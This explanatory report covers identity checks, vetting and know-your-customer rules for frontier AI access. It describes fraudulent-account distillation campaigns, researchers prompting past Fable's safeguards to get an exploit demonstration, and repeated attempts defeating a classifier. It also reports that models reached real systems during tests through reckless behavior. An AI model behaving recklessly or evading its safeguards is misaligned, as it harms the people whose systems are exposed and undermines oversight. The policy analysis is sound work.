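Checking a passport confirms a customer's identity but not their intentions, so companies with stricter programs also ask why the customer needs access. OpenAI considers the planned use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Anthropic estimated that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so it chose partners largely for what they have to protect.

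Vetting can also determine which behavioral limits apply to a user. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to chosen partners. Fable's safeguards don't restrict someone who gets hold of a Mythos account.

The checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them.

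### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly using Claude to improve their own models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies got around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude.

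MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The companies reached American models through commercial services that resell access to them. These services run large networks of accounts, so when Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to spot.

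The episode shows how little a ban achieves when users can easily open new accounts. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. The episode doesn't show that Anthropic's ID-and-selfie checks fail, because it took place before they began.

Requiring a different face and passport for each account would have made a network of that size much more expensive. But a company could get the same 16 million exchanges through far fewer accounts. If a verified business account could have 100,000 exchanges without arousing suspicion, 160 accounts would be enough. Identity checks therefore have to be combined with checks on what each account is doing.

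Anthropic traced the campaigns without having verified anyone's identity, using internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The attribution rests mainly on Anthropic's own records, although some industry partners saw the same activity on their systems. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In response to the campaigns, it strengthened verification in its programs for students, security researchers and startups, which the resellers had exploited most often.

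### A ban on foreigners that shut out everyone

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was switching off both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

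Anthropic later confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The ID checks Anthropic had introduced two months earlier were of little help. Only some users had been through them, and a driver's license, which the company accepts, usually doesn't show citizenship. A passport does, but many Americans don't have one. Anthropic would have had to collect new documents from a vast number of people that evening. A Chinese game company could have used the identity numbers it already had to tell most Chinese citizens from foreigners.

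The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that this was routine defensive work. It tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep this ability from them.

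On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide again on July 1.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier instead of introducing a nationality check. The classifier is a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. In more than 99% of cases, it stops the technique that Amazon reported. When it blocks a request, Fable's users get an answer from an older, weaker model. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government had first restricted who could use the model, but it eventually accepted a tighter limit on what the model would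 do for any user.

The directive has still made nationality a practical concern for other AI companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A list of partners is much easier to enforce at short notice than a rule about every user's nationality.

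### Access bought from someone else

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24, 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers used tools that let AI models search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human help. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said attackers combined these tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets software send requests to a model.

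A reseller defeats an identity check much as a grandparent does by lending out a game account, but does it for money and for many strangers at once. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or share it outside their organization, but it has to detect violations from account activity.

The NCSC did not say how many attackers bought access and how many ran open models, so it is impossible to tell how many attacks better account checks would have prevented. The agency also found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and that ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its report is good evidence that criminals get resold access, but much weaker evidence that they get access to the most closely guarded models.

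### When one failure is enough

The evidence about children applies only partly to AI access. It shows how people evade identity checks and, in the case of the American pornography laws, how readily they move to services without them. But a rule for minors can succeed without stopping everyone. If a gaming limit halved average play, most parents would call that a good result, even if some teenagers still played all night on a parent's account.

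A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to meet a different standard. Suppose that 200 people want to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and that each has a 1% chance of getting past the checks and obtaining the help they need. Even though the check stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one person succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

To lower that to 5%, the company would have to reduce each person's chance to about one in 3,900. For comparison, Australia's social media rule would be unusually successful if only one child in a hundred got past it.

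The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but often they won't be. If all 200 people rely on the same reseller, they could all get in or all be stopped, depending on whether it is found and closed. The figures of 200 people and 1% are also only illustrative, since nobody knows how many people would try.

The same problem affects organizations that a company has vetted carefully. Project Glasswing has around 200 partners. If each had a 1% chance of leaking a login, the chance of at least one leak would again be about 87%. Anthropic therefore has reason to demand good security from its partners as well as good intentions.

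Several imperfect barriers together can still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that each of the 200 people has a 1% chance of getting an account, and that safeguards in the model then stop nine out of ten of those who do. Each person's chance of success falls to 0.1%, and the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 18%. An attacker who gets the model's help must still carry out the attack, and the target may be well defended.

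Most teenagers who evade a check have little money and no special skills, while a foreign intelligence service has plenty of both. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, cites Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. AI companies do have one advantage over social media platforms, because they can examine 200 organizations one at a time, while a platform could not do that with every teenager in Australia.

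### What a verified identity still achieves

Identity checks can stop a banned person from returning with a new account. If 20 attackers can each open ten accounts, one after another, with a 1% chance of success on each, they have 200 attempts and the chance that at least one succeeds is again 87%. If the company can recognize each person and ban them after the first attempt, the attackers have only 20 attempts and the chance falls to about 18%. OpenAI's rule that a person may verify only one account is therefore important.

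OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to use a hardware key, a small device that makes some kinds of sharing harder. The owner can lend it but can't copy it, as with the protected key in the European age-verification app. It also keeps out a thief who has stolen only a password.

A verified identity can also help investigators after an attack. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists this among OpenAI's likely motives, because the company could trace a dangerous prompt that got past its safeguards to a real person. Forrester also expects the checks to help block developers from barred countries and protect the models from copying. Anthropic's tracing of the distillation accounts shows that a company can learn a lot without identity documents, but a checked name would give it a better starting point. If the attacker used a stolen or rented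 identity, the name leads to the wrong person, who may then have to prove their innocence.

Deterrence is harder to measure. If the prospect of being traced reduced the number of attackers from 200 to 50, the chance of at least one success would fall from 87% to about 40%. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that Anthropic's checks will have some deterrent effect, but nobody has published a measurement of it. The effect is likely to be strongest on people who live where the police could arrest them, and weakest on groups that a foreign state protects.

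These benefits depend on keeping records, which creates a privacy risk. Anthropic stores customers' data from Fable for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. If a company can link those conversations to a passport, the combined record is more revealing than either one alone, and the breaches at IDScan and Discord's contractor show that identity documents can be exposed.

### Models that need no account, and models that misbehave

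Account checks don't cover open-weight models at all. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't ban users or see what they do with the model.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. RUSI reports that some are close to the best closed models on tests of hacking ability, although closed models still lead at the hardest kinds of exploitation. That lead gives defenders such as Glasswing's partners some time to repair flaws with Mythos before a comparable open model appears, but it doesn't protect software that nobody has repaired by then.

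Identity checks on closed models can speed up the move to open ones. Forrester suggests that some users will respond to Anthropic's checks by switching to companies that don't ask for ID or by running their own models. For most people this would be a harmless choice about privacy. But attackers have the most reason to switch, and if they do, total misuse could stay the same.

Identity checks on users also cannot stop a model from causing harm on its own. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed. None of this required anyone to get past an identity check. In the cases it disclosed, Anthropic blamed a mistake that had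 connected the tests to the internet, along with reckless behavior by its models. Better isolation and training address those causes.

### Removing the ability instead of checking the user

A developer can also try to limit what a model can do. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

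The limit applies to every user and needs no identity check. It also remains in place when someone downloads the model, which anyone could do after Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

The scores also show that the limit was weak. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it, and someone with the weights and enough computing power can train it further on such material. The 81% score suggests that the model can hack, though one test can't show how useful it would be in a real attack.

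Anthropic's approach with Fable has the opposite strengths. The model keeps its full ability, and classifiers around it block dangerous requests. Anthropic can improve the classifiers within days, as it did in June, and can remove them for defenders it trusts. But they work only while Anthropic runs the model, so anyone who stole the weights could run it without them.

Repeated attempts can also get past a classifier. If it blocks 99% of requests and a user can try 200 times, something will probably get through. Anthropic says that what gets through in the case Amazon reported is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it blocks many harmless requests to leave a margin for error. Account bans help by limiting how many attempts each person gets, which is one reason to use identity checks and behavioral limits together.

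### Know-your-customer rules for AI and computing

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities. Some governments want to impose similar duties on companies that supply computing power, and these duties could also apply to companies that supply AI models. The legal position is different for computing suppliers and model suppliers.

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for cloud computing, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, that would make American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks, certify their procedures every year and answer for their foreign resellers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. If it took effect, providers would first have to find out which customers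 were foreign, a problem similar to the one Anthropic faced in June.

Export rules on advanced chips already require sellers to know something about their buyers. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department confirmed on May 31, 2026 that sellers need a license to supply these chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company receiving them is in another country. Sellers therefore have to check who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. A January 2025 rule for the chip industry also added a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

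These controls can also cover cloud services. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* describes guidance under which a company may need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a Chinese firm, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. As in American children's privacy law, the duty depends on what the company knows, but export law also treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

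RUSI describes a patchwork of standards for access to AI models, which each laboratory sets for its own customers. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides a voluntary arrangement for the government to see some new models before release. That arrangement does not include checks on ordinary users.

Supporters of know-your-customer rules can point to other industries that already follow them. The Commerce Department did so when it argued for the cloud proposal, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A common rule would also stop companies from gaining an advantage by asking fewer questions than their competitors. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories and cloud companies. Verified identities could make bans more effective too, because a person banned by one company for planning an attack would find it harder to open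 an account with another.

Sharing bans between companies is also dangerous, because a mistake at one company could shut an innocent person out of every major model. OpenAI already tells rejected applicants that it can't give them details about the decision. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it. It also warns that countries outside the United States could lose access overnight, as they did in June, and may turn to Chinese open models as a result. A government that can decide which customers a company may serve can also put strong pressure on that company.

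The case for mandatory checks is strongest where there are few customers and each could do great harm. Training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips for weeks or months. Only a few customers rent that many at once, so checking them carefully would hardly affect anyone else. Requiring chip providers to make these checks would also cover developers who never open an account with an American AI company, though not those who own their chips or rent them from a provider the rule doesn't cover.

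The case for identity checks is much weaker for everyday chatbot use. Forrester compares asking a chatbot a simple question, such as how a sports team plays, to an ordinary web search, which requires no identification. A universal check would collect documents from hundreds of millions of people to find a handful of attackers, who have the most reason to rent an identity or download a model. Running an existing open-weight model also takes far less computing power than training one, so an attacker's cloud bill might look like any small business's.
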